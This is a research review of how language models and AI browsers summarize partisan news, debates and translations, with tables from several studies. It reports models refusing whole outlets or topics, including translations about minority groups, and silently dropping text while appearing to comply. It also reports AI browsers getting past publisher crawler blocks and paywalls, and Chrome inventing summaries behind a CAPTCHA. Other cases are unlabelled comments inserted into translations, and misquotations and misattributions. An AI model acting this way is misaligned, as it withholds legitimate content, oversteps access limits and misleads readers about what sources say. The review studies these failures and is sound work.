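For *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), Huang, Maab and Yamagishi collected 742 articles about 181 events, each covered by at least one left, one center and one right outlet. They tested 13 openly available models from three families: Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. One test used only events with equal numbers of articles from each side, and a classifier estimated how much of each summary leaned left, center or right. If a model represented its sources equally, each share should be about a third.

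The table gives results for the smallest, a medium and the largest model in each family. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

| Model | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1B | 41.4% | 21.1% | 37.5% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 26.8% | 18.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 25.1% | 9.3% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3, 1B | 30.7% | 19.9% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 39.2% | 6.8% | 54.0% |
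| Llama 3, 70B | 38.2% | 5.3% | 56.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 54.1% | 6.5% | 39.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 44.0% | 8.2% | 47.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 26.6% | 22.3% | 51.1% |

The right had a larger share than the left in 10 of the 13 models, and the center had less than a third in all of them. In a separate set of runs, Huang and colleagues varied whether a left, center or right article came first and found no significant effect on any of their five measures of fairness.

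The small share for the center is weak evidence against the models. The expected third comes from ratings of the outlets, and the test doesn't include the classifier's scores for the original articles. If the classifier seldom rates anything as center, it would produce this result even if the summaries were balanced. The differences between models are more informative, because the same classifier scored all of them. It rated 66% of the largest Gemma model's output as right-leaning, compared with 39% of the smallest Qwen model's.

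Larger models were not more balanced. Larger versions of Gemma and Qwen were to the right of smaller ones, while Llama hardly changed with size. Huang and colleagues conclude that medium-sized models offer the best compromise across their five measures, but these measures can conflict. The largest Qwen model had the smallest gap in its family between the most and least represented leanings, but it was also the worst at matching the mix of leanings in its sources. The fairest size therefore depends on whether a summary should give every side equal space or reflect its sources.

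### Disagreement about direction

Older research mostly reported a tilt toward Democrats. In *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral* (Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2024), four models summarized 20,344 articles on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Each model wrote a default summary, a pro-Democratic one and a pro-Republican one. The researchers then trained one classifier to tell default summaries from pro-Democratic ones and another to tell them from pro-Republican ones, treating lower accuracy as a sign that the two kinds of summary were more alike.

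The default summaries were generally closer to the pro-Democratic versions. The largest difference in accuracy between the two classifiers was 9.5 percentage points, on gun control, followed by 6.1 points on healthcare. But the comparison left out the original articles, and if those leaned left, faithful summaries would too. The models may also have exaggerated the pro-Republican versions more, which would make them easier to recognize. All four models are now several generations old.

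A year earlier, Zhou and Tan, in *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, had swapped the names of Donald Trump and Joe Biden in news articles. The summaries gave Trump less prominence than Biden in the same context. This is much closer to a test of unequal treatment, but less prominence isn't clearly good or bad for a politician, since it could remove an accusation as easily as an achievement. Swapping names can also create a story that conflicts with what the model learned about the two men, so the two versions may not be equally plausible. Llama 3.3 responded to a similar mismatch in Park and Kim's experiment. After summarizing an article about Trump that the prompt attributed to Breitbart, it added a note that the article seemed too liberal in tone to have come from there.

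Models can also lean one way when they write and another when they summarize. Yoo and Shin, in *Fair or Framed?*, examined 10,850 articles that seven models had written from sets of political opinions. They found a persistent leftward lean, even when the opinions were balanced. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, measured a rightward lean in summaries of balanced news.

The rightward lean in that study and Edge's stronger softening of the right can both be real. Huang and colleagues measured where a finished summary stood politically, while the browser audit measured how far each summary had moved from its article. A summary of a strongly right-wing column can be half as forceful as the column and still lean right.

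## What summaries leave out: refused sources, dropped claims and missing speakers

The browser audit's findings about right-leaning news don't cover Breitbart or ZeroHedge, a financial and political blog. Xia and colleagues considered both outlets, but the browsers consistently declined to summarize their pages, even though the articles were accessible. For someone who relies on these tools, losing a whole outlet matters more than any change of tone. Smaller omissions, such as a missing speaker or a dropped accusation, are more common and much harder to notice.

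### Why browsers refuse whole outlets

A browser might decline to summarize an outlet for at least three reasons. The model or a separate filter may reject the text's content as unsafe. The publisher may block AI tools from its website. The browser's maker, or an employer that manages the browser, may have put the outlet on a list of sites that the assistant is not allowed to read.

The limited evidence best fits a setting that blocks particular sites. On Breitbart pages, Comet replied that it could not access the page because of the user's or organization's settings. Companies with a Perplexity Enterprise account can bar the assistant from chosen sites, as Morales explains in *Managing Comet Assistant permissions*. But Xia and colleagues used Comet without a subscription, so an employer's list probably wasn't the cause. Perplexity may have its own default list, or the message may be a stock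 reply for several kinds of failure. Comet also refused the outlets as a whole, whereas a safety filter would probably have let through some of their milder articles.

A publisher block is less likely. Many publishers tell AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away. According to CJR's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (2025), this doesn't stop AI browsers, because websites can't distinguish them from a person using Chrome. Comet and OpenAI's Atlas browser both retrieved a subscriber-only article from MIT Technology Review. The ordinary chat versions of ChatGPT and Perplexity could not, because the magazine had blocked their crawlers.

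A browser's maker can choose to avoid an outlet. Atlas seemed to avoid publishers that were suing OpenAI, though CJR did not observe this with Comet. When asked to summarize a New York Times article, Atlas instead summarized four other outlets' coverage of the topic. For a PCMag article, it pieced together a summary from tweets, syndicated copies and other outlets' reports.

Right-wing politics alone doesn't explain the refusals. The audit's final set includes 993 of the 1,000 sampled Fox News articles and 664 from One America News, which has almost the same right-wing rating. Xia and colleagues quote only Comet's message, so the reasons in Edge and Chrome are less clear. Pasting the text of a Breitbart article into each assistant would be a simple test. If the assistant summarized it, the web address would be triggering the refusal rather than the content.

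When a CAPTCHA (a test that checks whether a visitor is human) blocked Chrome from seeing a page, it sometimes wrote a plausible summary instead of refusing. The researchers discarded 484 such responses from Chrome's first round, about 3% of its apparent summaries.

### Refusals over contested topics

Early chatbots sometimes refused whole topics. *How LLM Guardrails Often Prove Fatal To Breaking & Major Story News Analysis*, by the GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, describes major commercial models refusing to summarize anything related to events in Gaza. It was written when Google's chatbot was still called Bard. OpenAI later relaxed its restrictions, while Bard continued to refuse. GDELT's *ChatGPT Experiments* reports that ChatGPT warned of a possible policy violation while summarizing a Russian television news broadcast. This was only a warning, but GDELT worried about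 losing access to the service.

By 2026, browsers rarely refused to summarize an article because of its content, at least for the 15 outlets in the audit. Xia and colleagues sampled 15,000 articles on topics such as abortion, guns and the Israel conflict. After repeated attempts, they obtained usable summaries of 97% of the articles from Edge, 99% from Chrome and 99.8% from Comet. Technical faults caused some of the remaining failures, so lasting refusals over content must have been even rarer.

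In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) tracked refusals by repeatedly asking models, over several months, to reproduce the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. The Chinese model DeepSeek refused about 31% of pages on topics sensitive in China, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.

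Refusals could also change without announcement. In late August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% within two weeks, while GPT-5's did not rise. The researchers had collected about ten pages per topic, so this increase represents only about four pages.

These rates are for repeating a text and may exaggerate how often the models would refuse to summarize one. GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in almost 70% of its refusals, and some refusals offered a summary instead.

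GPT-5's lower refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean that it leaves less out. Dai and colleagues found that newer models increasingly replaced or removed parts of a text while appearing to comply, and they did not count this as refusal. When a model refuses openly, the reader at least knows that something is missing.

### Speakers in the middle of a debate

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) tested whether summaries of debates represent every speaker. The study used 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, with 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers. The debates are old because the Parliament later stopped publishing official translations of its transcripts. Five models wrote the summaries: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and two small open models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3.

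To measure how well a summary represented a speaker, the researchers had another model, Qwen3, reconstruct the speaker's issues, positions, arguments and proposals from the summary alone. They then compared the reconstruction with the original speech using BERTScore, which matches words by similarity of meaning. A speaker whom the summary never mentions scores zero. If the summary credits one person's argument to another, both of their scores fall.

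The paper illustrates the method with a short debate about office spending. John wants more money for doughnuts, Paul thinks that would be a waste, and Ringo would rather buy pastries.

| Summary of the debate | Score for the whole text | Average score by speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's views swapped | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Accurate paraphrase | 0.62 | 0.56 |

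When BERTScore compares the whole texts, an accurate paraphrase scores lower than a summary that omits Ringo. Scoring by speaker puts the paraphrase ahead, but only slightly, so the method still penalizes rewording heavily. The reconstruction step seems reliable. Three experts checked it for 30 speakers and rated the extracted information accurate in 96% of their judgments.

The next table shows predicted scores for the first speaker, one in the middle and the last, calculated from the study's regression coefficients. "One step" means the model summarized the whole debate at once. "Staged" refers to the study's proposed remedy. The scores measure similarity, not the percentage of a speech kept in the summary.

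| Model | One step: first | Middle | Last | Staged: first | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The Claude models strongly favored early speakers, and GPT-5 favored them slightly. Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favored the last speakers and left out many in the middle. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly reduce the effect of speaking order in any of them.

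The staged method worked better. The model first summarized each speech separately under fixed headings, such as position and proposal. It then wrote one summary of all the positions, another of all the proposals and so on, and finally merged them. This made the scores more even, but partly by lowering those of early speakers. The second step, combining the speeches by heading, was essential for the small models. Without it, Phi-4's predicted score for the last speaker rose to 0.55, while the middle speaker's stayed at 0.08.

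After controlling for speaking order, Cunningham and colleagues also found that both Claude models represented left-of-center parties better than others. Phi-4 showed the same pattern with the staged methods, but its one-step summaries left out too many speakers to compare parties. The gap was mainly in coverage, with summaries including less of what the other parties' members said. Precision can't reveal this kind of bias because it measures only the accuracy of what a summary includes.

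These unequal outcomes don't necessarily show unequal treatment, because the analysis didn't control for speech length or the speaker's role in the debate, and either could differ between parties. Results were also worse for speakers of less widely used languages, even when the models worked from the official English translations. Some of that gap may come from the translations, or from BERTScore being less reliable in those languages.

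### Debates that lose their opposition

A summary can mention many speakers and still misrepresent the debate if it drops mostly one side's arguments. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, measured this by giving each proposal a strength between 0 and 1. The strength starts at 0.5, rises with supporting arguments and falls with opposing ones.

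Each argument starts with a strength of 0.2. Two arguments on the same side, with strengths a and b, have a combined strength of a + b − ab, so each extra argument adds a little less. Suppose a proposal has three supporters and one opponent, and nobody responds to their arguments. The combined support is 0.49 and the opposition is 0.20. The difference is 0.29, so the proposal moves 29% of the way from 0.5 to 1 and ends at 0.64. If a summary drops the opponent, the proposal ends at 0.74.

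One of the real proposals, to continue a program to improve regulation, had a strength of 0.47 in the original debate, which indicates slight opposition. Its strength was 0.54 in Claude Sonnet's summary but 0.89 in Claude Haiku's, which would suggest near-consensus. Haiku's summary contained three arguments for the proposal and one against, while Sonnet's had five for and six against. For every proposal in that debate, the strength in Haiku's summary differed from the original by more than 0.1.

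The study reports results for only two debates. It used Claude Haiku to classify which arguments support or oppose each other, and its labels matched human labels only 68% of the time. Some look doubtful, such as the one that counts a general remark that Europe cannot isolate itself as support for the regulation program. The exact strengths are therefore uncertain, but the missing opposition is visible in the summaries themselves.

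### Separate summaries of left and right

One way to avoid losing a side is to ask for a separate summary of each. *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives* (Deas and McKeown, 2025) introduces a test of this called PoliSum, which covers 907 political controversies from The Flip Side, a publication that collects commentary from the left and right. For each controversy, a model receives about ten unlabeled passages from both sides and has to write one sentence on the left's view and one on the right's. The Flip Side's own summaries serve as references.

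The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama. Six political science students rated summaries by three of the models, along with the reference summaries. They judged whether each summary captured the side's stance, what the stance was about, how strongly the side held it, how much its commentators agreed and what reasons they gave.

GPT-4o scored higher than the human-written references on all five measures. The largest gap was for reasons, at 2.9 versus 1.8, but its summaries were twice as long as the references, which gave it more room for reasons. The much smaller Mistral 7B scored below the references on stance, intensity and agreement.

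Deas and McKeown conclude that all the models struggled to be faithful to the intended side, but they relied on automatic scores that don't seem reliable. For a controversy about Attorney General William Barr's testimony, a summary of the left's view scored 0.8 out of 100 on one measure, while a summary of the right's view scored 94.4. The researchers noticed no errors in either summary.

The evidence about which passages the models used is more convincing. T5, Flan-T5 and Mistral 7B drew about equally on both sides' passages, whichever side they were supposed to summarize. BART, an older model, drew more on the right's passages even when summarizing the left. The stronger models mostly distinguished the two sides correctly, but every model drew more on the first passage than on later ones. GPT-4o and the newest Llama favored the first passage least, but still more than the human writers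 did.

The models also drew less on passages with either very few or very many emotionally arousing words, as human writers did to a lesser extent. The angriest commentators may therefore contribute less to a summary of their own side. Deas and McKeown suggest that such passages may express unusual views that are hard to combine with the rest. The omission is still a problem for anyone who wants a record of inflammatory commentary, because the most inflammatory passages are the most likely to be left out.

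Later work suggests that generating several summaries and choosing the one that scores best could help. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) reports that this method, called reranking, produced highly faithful summaries without making them copy more from the source.

### Dropped claims

Omission can also happen within a single speaker's argument. Consider this summary of the bus-lane monologue:

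> A radio host discusses the mayor's bus-lane plan, which costs $40 million. He says that shops on Mill Street have lost a third of their trade, but that the buses run faster.

The source supports everything in the summary, but the summary keeps only the host's three least important claims (C4 to C6), so a reader would think he was weighing up a transport policy. It keeps half of the claims, but if they are weighted by importance, from six points for the most important down to one for the least, it scores only 6 out of 21, or 29%.

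No published study seems to have measured how often language models drop accusations, calls to action or false claims when they summarize real opinion columns, political speeches or podcasts. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of argument.

In *ARC*, Elaraby and Litman (2025) examined summaries of 1,049 Canadian legal cases and 40 computer graphics papers. They took the arguments that human annotators had marked as important and had GPT-4o split them into single facts. A language model then checked whether each summary included each fact, omitted it or got it wrong. The eight summarizers, all small open models, omitted between 28% and 56% of the facts but misstated fewer than 6%.

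All summaries omit something, so models should be compared with people. For the legal cases, the human summaries covered about 98% of the important facts, while the best model covered about 70%. That comparison favors the human summaries, because an argument counted as important only if it appeared in them. For the scientific papers, annotators had rated importance separately, and the best model covered about 80% of the facts, compared with 81–84% for the human summaries. Good models may therefore omit little more than people do, at least in scientific papers.

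In the legal cases, the models kept conclusions better than the issues and reasons behind them, and they drew more on the beginning and end of a document than on the middle. If both patterns applied to the bus-lane monologue, a summary would probably keep the final call to recall the mayor, and the opening accusation would be more likely to be kept because of its position. A summary with only C4 to C6 would then need another explanation, such as a tendency to avoid accusations.

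Dai and colleagues' study of refusals gives some reason to suspect this tendency. GPT-5 refused to repeat a Wikipedia page about the Weinstein effect, the wave of sexual misconduct allegations against prominent men that followed those against Harvey Weinstein. Its stated reason was that the allegations could be defamatory, and it offered a neutral overview instead. It also refused to repeat a page about "tech bros", on the stated grounds that it could not verify recent claims about real people. These examples don't show how GPT-5 summarizes an opinion column, and a model's stated reason for refusing may not be the real one. But a "neutral overview" of the host's monologue could easily leave out the alleged lie and the donor.

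Automatic methods are still poor at detecting dropped claims. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, propose changing one fact in a source and measuring how much the summary depends on it. They tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, where one summary in each pair included a fact that the other omitted. After they adjusted for harmless differences in wording, the method scored between 0.59 and 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

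Whether an omission does harm depends partly on the summary's purpose. Leaving out a false claim may keep a casual reader from believing it, but a researcher searching such summaries for hosts who spread the claim could miss the broadcast.

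## What summaries add: invented balance, inserted corrections and wrong attributions

In the browser audit by Xia and colleagues, about one in six summary sentences contained something the article did not support. Few of these sentences were entirely made up. More often, they attributed a claim to the wrong person or stated outright what the article only implied. In a political dispute, either error can mislead readers about what someone believes.

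### How accurate the browser summaries were

To measure accuracy, Xia and colleagues had a language model rewrite each summary as a list of standalone sentences, with names in place of pronouns. GPT-5.5 then compared each sentence with the article and labeled it supported, contradicted or unverifiable. A sentence with even one unsupported detail did not count as supported. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%, and 14.7% were unverifiable.

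| Browser | Supported | Unverifiable | Contradicted | Summaries without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 88.3% | 9.9% | 1.8% | 25.3% |
| Comet | 83.4% | 14.3% | 2.4% | 42.1% |
| Chrome | 76.6% | 20.1% | 3.3% | 12.1% |

Edge had the highest average accuracy, but Comet wrote far more summaries without errors. Either Comet's errors cluster in fewer summaries, or its summaries have fewer sentences that could be wrong. In all three browsers, most summaries had at least one unsupported sentence. GPT-5.5's labels seem reliable, since they matched human labels for 94% of a sample of 880 sentences.

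An outlet's politics made almost no difference to how accurately its articles were summarized. Within each browser, the average accuracy for left, center and right outlets differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Reason and MSNBC, which both publish a lot of commentary, had the most accurate summaries (87% and 86%), while Fox News and the Guardian had the least accurate (79% and 80%). So opinionated writing doesn't seem harder to summarize accurately, at least by this measure. But GPT-5.5 was instructed to ignore anything a summary said about the article's author, type or outlet, so a summary that presented an opinion column as a news report would lose no points for it.

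### What the unsupported sentences contained

An annotator also read the 880 sentences, which came from 90 summaries of 30 articles, and sorted the 163 unsupported ones by type.

| Type of error | Sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong attribution | 51 | Credits local officials with a rights advocate's estimate of 200 immigration agents |
| Overstated implication | 37 | States that a list of removed books ignored academic merit, which the article only implied |
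| Inaccurate wording | 27 | Turns "few attempts" at a reconciliation into none |
| Other material on the page | 19 | Takes a place name from the title of an embedded video |
| Accurate outside context | 19 | Explains that two stock indexes are Indian |
| Made-up claim | 9 | Says Trump withheld a date because of security concerns, though the article gave no reason |
| Silent correction | 1 | Gives the right title for a book that the article had misnamed |

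Each of the nine made-up claims was in a different summary, so 10% of the 90 summaries contained one. With a sample this small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%.

Xia and colleagues consider most of the errors relatively minor because made-up claims account for only about 1% of all sentences. That is fair for readers who just want the gist of the news, but in summaries of partisan material, wrong attributions and misleading implications can matter more than made-up claims. A summary that credits an accusation to the wrong politician misrepresents that person's position, which does more harm than a wrong detail about a stock index.

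### How two speakers come to share their claims

Many of the attribution errors arose when a summary bundled claims by different people. Suppose a news story about the bus-lane dispute contains two sentences: "The radio host said the mayor had lied" and "The traders' association said deliveries had become harder." A summary can merge them in three steps:

1. It groups the speakers, because both are complaining about the same plan: "The host and the traders' association said..."
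2. It groups their claims: "...that the mayor had lied and that deliveries had become harder."
3. The reader takes both speakers to have made both claims.

The story contained two attributions, but the merged sentence implies four, and two of them are false. For example, it implies that the association called the mayor a liar. The number of false attributions grows with the number of speakers. If three people make one claim each, the merged sentence implies nine attributions, six of them false.

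The table's estimate of 200 immigration agents comes from a real case. In the article, one rights advocate gave that number and predicted that raids in Chicago would start before dawn. Local officials said only that they expected raids in several cities. The summary attributed all of this to "rights advocates and local officials", which made the advocate's details sound official.

These errors are easy to miss because both claims appear in the source. A check that ignores who made each claim will pass the merged sentence. Even a careful check may find nothing that contradicts it, since articles rarely mention what someone did not say. That is probably why 40 of the 51 attribution errors in the audit were unverifiable and only 11 were contradicted.

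Merging speakers' claims does more harm in a summary of a partisan dispute than in a summary of two weather forecasts. The people grouped together in a partisan dispute are usually allies, but allies often differ in what they are willing to allege, so the summary can attribute the angriest speaker's accusation to the most cautious one. Readers are unlikely to notice, because they expect allies to agree. Attributing each claim separately avoids the error and takes only a few extra words: "The host said the mayor had lied, and the traders' association said deliveries had become harder."

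### Opinions that lose their owner

A summary can also leave out who made a claim. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested this in *Not Wrong, But Untrue* by giving ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM up to 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about attempts to ban TikTok in the US. They then asked questions that ranged from the main arguments for a ban to the details of particular court cases.

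Of the 40 responses, 12 contained at least one unsupported statement. The models presented opinions as facts but seldom invented names or numbers. For example, one senator's view at a hearing became a plain statement about the dangers of TikTok. Sometimes the models hedged with phrases such as "is seen as" but still left out who held the view. In the bus-lane example, this would produce "The mayor is seen as dishonest", which attributes one host's accusation to an unnamed public.

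The models also produced confident claims about the documents themselves, such as that an article was for a general audience. With partisan sources, a model that misclassifies the type of text could present a polemic as neutral analysis.

ChatGPT and Gemini each made errors in 40% of their responses, compared with 13% for NotebookLM, which cites passages from the documents. Hagar and colleagues sensibly recommend choosing tools that enforce attribution. But NotebookLM had 2 faulty responses out of 15, against 10 out of 25 for the other two, so its advantage could be chance. One researcher did all the labeling, and the documents covered a single topic. The study is therefore better evidence that these errors occur than of how common they are.

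### Invented balance

A summary can make a one-sided source look even-handed in at least three ways. The table illustrates each with the host's accusation that the mayor lied (C1).

| Change | Summary sentence | False impression |
|---|---|---|
| An argument becomes a discussion | The host discusses whether the mayor lied to shopkeepers. | He has not made up his mind. |
| An opposing view comes from outside | The host says the mayor lied, while her supporters say she consulted widely. | He mentioned her supporters. |
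| The claim gains a hedge | The host says the mayor may have lied to shopkeepers. | He is not sure. |

In the clearest real example, Edge wrote "discusses whether" where Comet wrote "argues that", which presents a conclusion as only a topic. Like a softened accusation, the weaker wording could easily pass an accuracy check.

An opposing view from outside is easier to catch, because a strict check would label it unverifiable.

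The position of a hedge in a sentence affects whose doubt it expresses. "The host says the mayor may have lied" makes the host sound unsure. "The host says, without giving evidence, that the mayor lied" keeps his claim as certain as he made it and adds a comment by the summarizer. Readers may disagree about whether that comment belongs in the summary.

The evidence for invented balance consists of examples. Xia and colleagues did not count how often phrases such as "discusses whether" appeared, and they do not report whether any of the 19 sentences with accurate outside context supplied an opposing view. No published study seems to have measured how often models add balance when they summarize opinion columns, speeches or talk shows.

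There is better evidence that summaries remove hedges. In the audit, "few attempts" became none, and Hagar and colleagues found that summaries made tentative statements definite. As with added fear, summaries that made neutral articles sound negative had generally dropped the context that softened the criticism. Models might hedge a partisan's accusations and sharpen a reporter's cautious prose, pushing both toward the same moderate tone, but nobody appears to have tested this.

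### Corrections without a label

The audit's one silent correction was harmless. An article had given a chapter title from Anthony Fauci's memoir as the title of the book. The summary gave the book's real title and said the other was the title of an excerpt. Readers got the right information, but anyone using the summary to check the outlet's accuracy would have missed the mistake.

Silent corrections seem to be rare in news summaries, with one case in 880 sentences. They could be much more common in summaries of a broadcast full of false claims, because the model would have far more to correct.

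More worryingly, the GDELT Project's *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode "Values"* describes language models adding comments to the texts they translate. In its example, a Russian government statement says that Russia will stay in Ukraine until it has removed all the Nazis, and the translation adds a sentence calling this a false justification for an unprovoked invasion. The post is undated but probably from late August or September 2023, judging by its place in a list of posts by its author, Kalev Leetaru.

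Nothing marks the extra sentence as the model's own, so anyone who read only the translation would think that the Russian government had admitted to lying about the war. GDELT points out that human analysts and automated systems would flag such a remarkable admission and waste time on it.

GDELT also describes how models can change a text's tone. A model might replace "Bidenomics" with "President Biden's economic policies", which could make an attack on Biden read as neutral or even favorable. In the most extreme cases, according to GDELT, models rewrote Kremlin statements to praise the Ukrainian government and condemn Putin.

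Models sometimes refused to translate. In GDELT's *More Experiments With LLM Translation*, Google's PaLM refused to translate a passage from a Chinese news article in 6 of 11 attempts. GDELT's *Discrimination, Bias & Western Utopia In LLM-Based Machine Translation* found that refusals were much more common for news about discrimination, non-Western religions, indigenous peoples, and women's and LGBTQ+ issues. Safety rules meant to protect these groups could therefore remove coverage of them from a translated archive.

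These accounts are useful warnings but weak evidence. GDELT gives no figures for changes of tone or added comments, and it introduces the Russian statement as something a government "might" say, so the example is probably an illustration. The models are also several generations old. Still, a translation is supposed to keep everything in the source, so saving space can't explain these changes.

### Opinion and fact in answers to news questions

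The most extensive evidence of added opinion comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published with the BBC in October 2025. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions included "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each prompt also asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

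Journalists at the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They counted a problem as significant if it could materially affect the reader's understanding. 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, and 20% had a significant problem with accuracy. Including minor problems, 81% had at least one.

| Significant problem | All | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
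|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 45% | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% |
| Missing or unsupportive sources | 31% | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% |
| Too little context | 14% | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% |
| Altered or invented quotations | 12% | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Editorializing | 6% | 4% | 3% | 11% | 7% |

Including minor cases, 24% of answers blurred opinion and fact, and 20% of answers that used or claimed to use the broadcaster's content editorialized, meaning they added a judgment that was absent from the source. The editorializing figures cover only that group of answers, and the quotation figures cover only answers that contained a quotation.

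Some answers presented one side's position as fact. Copilot explained Trump's tariffs by repeating the White House's account of how it had calculated them, without attributing the account or mentioning that several economists had refuted it. In another answer, Copilot stated that NATO offers the best security guarantees in modern history, a claim it took from an interview with a Czech politician.

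Other summaries attributed opinions to broadcasters that had not expressed them. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among Orbán's critics, though SVT had only reported what his critics said. ChatGPT described Trump's methods for setting tariffs as "simplistic, even flawed" and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word. Unlike invented balance, these additions make a neutral source look partisan.

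The assistants may have been getting better at separating opinion from fact. Among the answers rated by the BBC, the share with a significant problem of this kind fell from 12% in a study of December 2024 answers to 3% six months later. However, the earlier study mostly used paid or business versions of the assistants, and each sample contained only a few hundred answers.

The study tested answers to questions, not summaries of a supplied text. The assistants had to find, choose and combine sources, and each step could introduce errors that a browser summarizing an open page would avoid. Many answers failed because their information was out of date or their links didn't support the claims. Asking the assistants to use a particular broadcaster may also have encouraged Gemini to name that broadcaster without using its reporting. All four assistants have since changed considerably.

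Xia and colleagues argue that their results revise the pessimistic picture from studies like the broadcasters'. The results differ partly because their browser audit counted unsupported sentences, while the broadcasters rated whole answers. In that audit, 58% to 88% of summaries had at least one unsupported sentence, depending on the browser. That isn't far from the 81% of answers in which the broadcasters found at least a minor problem, although the two studies judged errors by different standards.

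### Altered quotations

Readers expect words in quotation marks to be exact, so a changed quotation can mislead them more than a loose paraphrase. In the EBU study, Perplexity misquoted a union leader on a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham. It changed her phrase "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions", which made her sound less angry. The same answer contained two other quotations that the BBC could not find anywhere. Elsewhere, ChatGPT quoted a statement correctly but credited it to Volodymyr Zelensky instead of his economy minister.

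Yoo and Shin found a much higher error rate in news articles they had models write. They gave each model ten statements, each with the speaker's name, and told it not to distort them. Between 33% and 38% of the quotations in the articles gave the speaker the opposite political stance, so that a right-wing supporter might appear to make a left-wing point. Overall, more of these reversals made right-wing speakers left-wing than the other way around, but the share varied widely between models. It was 52% for GPT-4o and 67% for a version of DeepSeek-R1.

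This test had models write articles, so its results may not carry over to summaries. The prompt described the model as a journalist with no obligation to be neutral, which encouraged it to take a side. GPT-3.5 wrote the statements, so they were not real quotations. The models tested date from early 2025 or before.

The rate is also close to what randomly mixing up the speakers would produce. The share of left-wing statements in each set, p, was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. If an article copied the statements perfectly but attached the names at random, each quotation would have a 2p(1 − p) chance of being attributed to someone from the other side. That chance is 18%, 42% or 50%, depending on the mix, and 34% on average. The reported rates don't distinguish a rewritten opinion from a correct statement under the wrong name, so mixed-up names, in the articles or in the scoring, could account for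 much of the result.

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) compares texts that people had written with language models' versions of them. In one collection of texts about abortion, one model reversed the stance of 1.7% of the texts in favor and 16.6% of those against. A classifier judged the stance of both versions, so some of these reversals may be labeling errors.

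## Why models distort partisan text, and what has been tried to prevent it

The browser audit by Xia and colleagues shows that summaries soften partisan articles, but it can't show why, because the researchers could test only the finished browsers. Each browser combines a model, its training, the company's instructions and an interface. Experiments that change one of these at a time suggest that training and instructions both matter, while the need to shorten the text explains only part of the softening. Most of these experiments used small models or tasks other than summarizing. No published study seems to show that a remedy works on current models when they summarize partisan media.

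### Pressure to compress

Longer articles in the audit lost more of their anger, so shortening probably causes some of the distortion. But even a very short summary can promote an interpretation. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) examined 15,499 one-sentence summaries that 27 systems produced from BBC articles. They counted a summary as framed if it steered the reader toward one interpretation through its emphasis, judgmental wording or assignment of blame. Three GPT models classified each summary by vote, and the researchers adjusted the totals using expert labels for 320 summaries.

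Large models such as GPT-4 and Claude often framed the news more than BBC journalists did. In political news, about 53% of the journalists' summaries had a frame, and nearly all of the more capable models exceeded that. The study didn't label the original articles, so some of this framing may be faithful, but even a one-sentence summary clearly has room for a slant. Systems with extra training on BBC summaries framed less often than their base versions, which suggests both training and length affect framing.

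Models also change the opinions in a text when they don't have to shorten it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, three models revised 86 student essays about self-driving cars. Even when the instruction allowed only grammar corrections, the revisions changed the meaning significantly. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so America was perhaps not ready for them. Claude Haiku reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and concluded that America would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently.

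In the same study, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to GPT-4o-mini. Heavy use of the model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in neutral essays. But participants chose how much to rely on it, so those without a firm opinion may have used it more.

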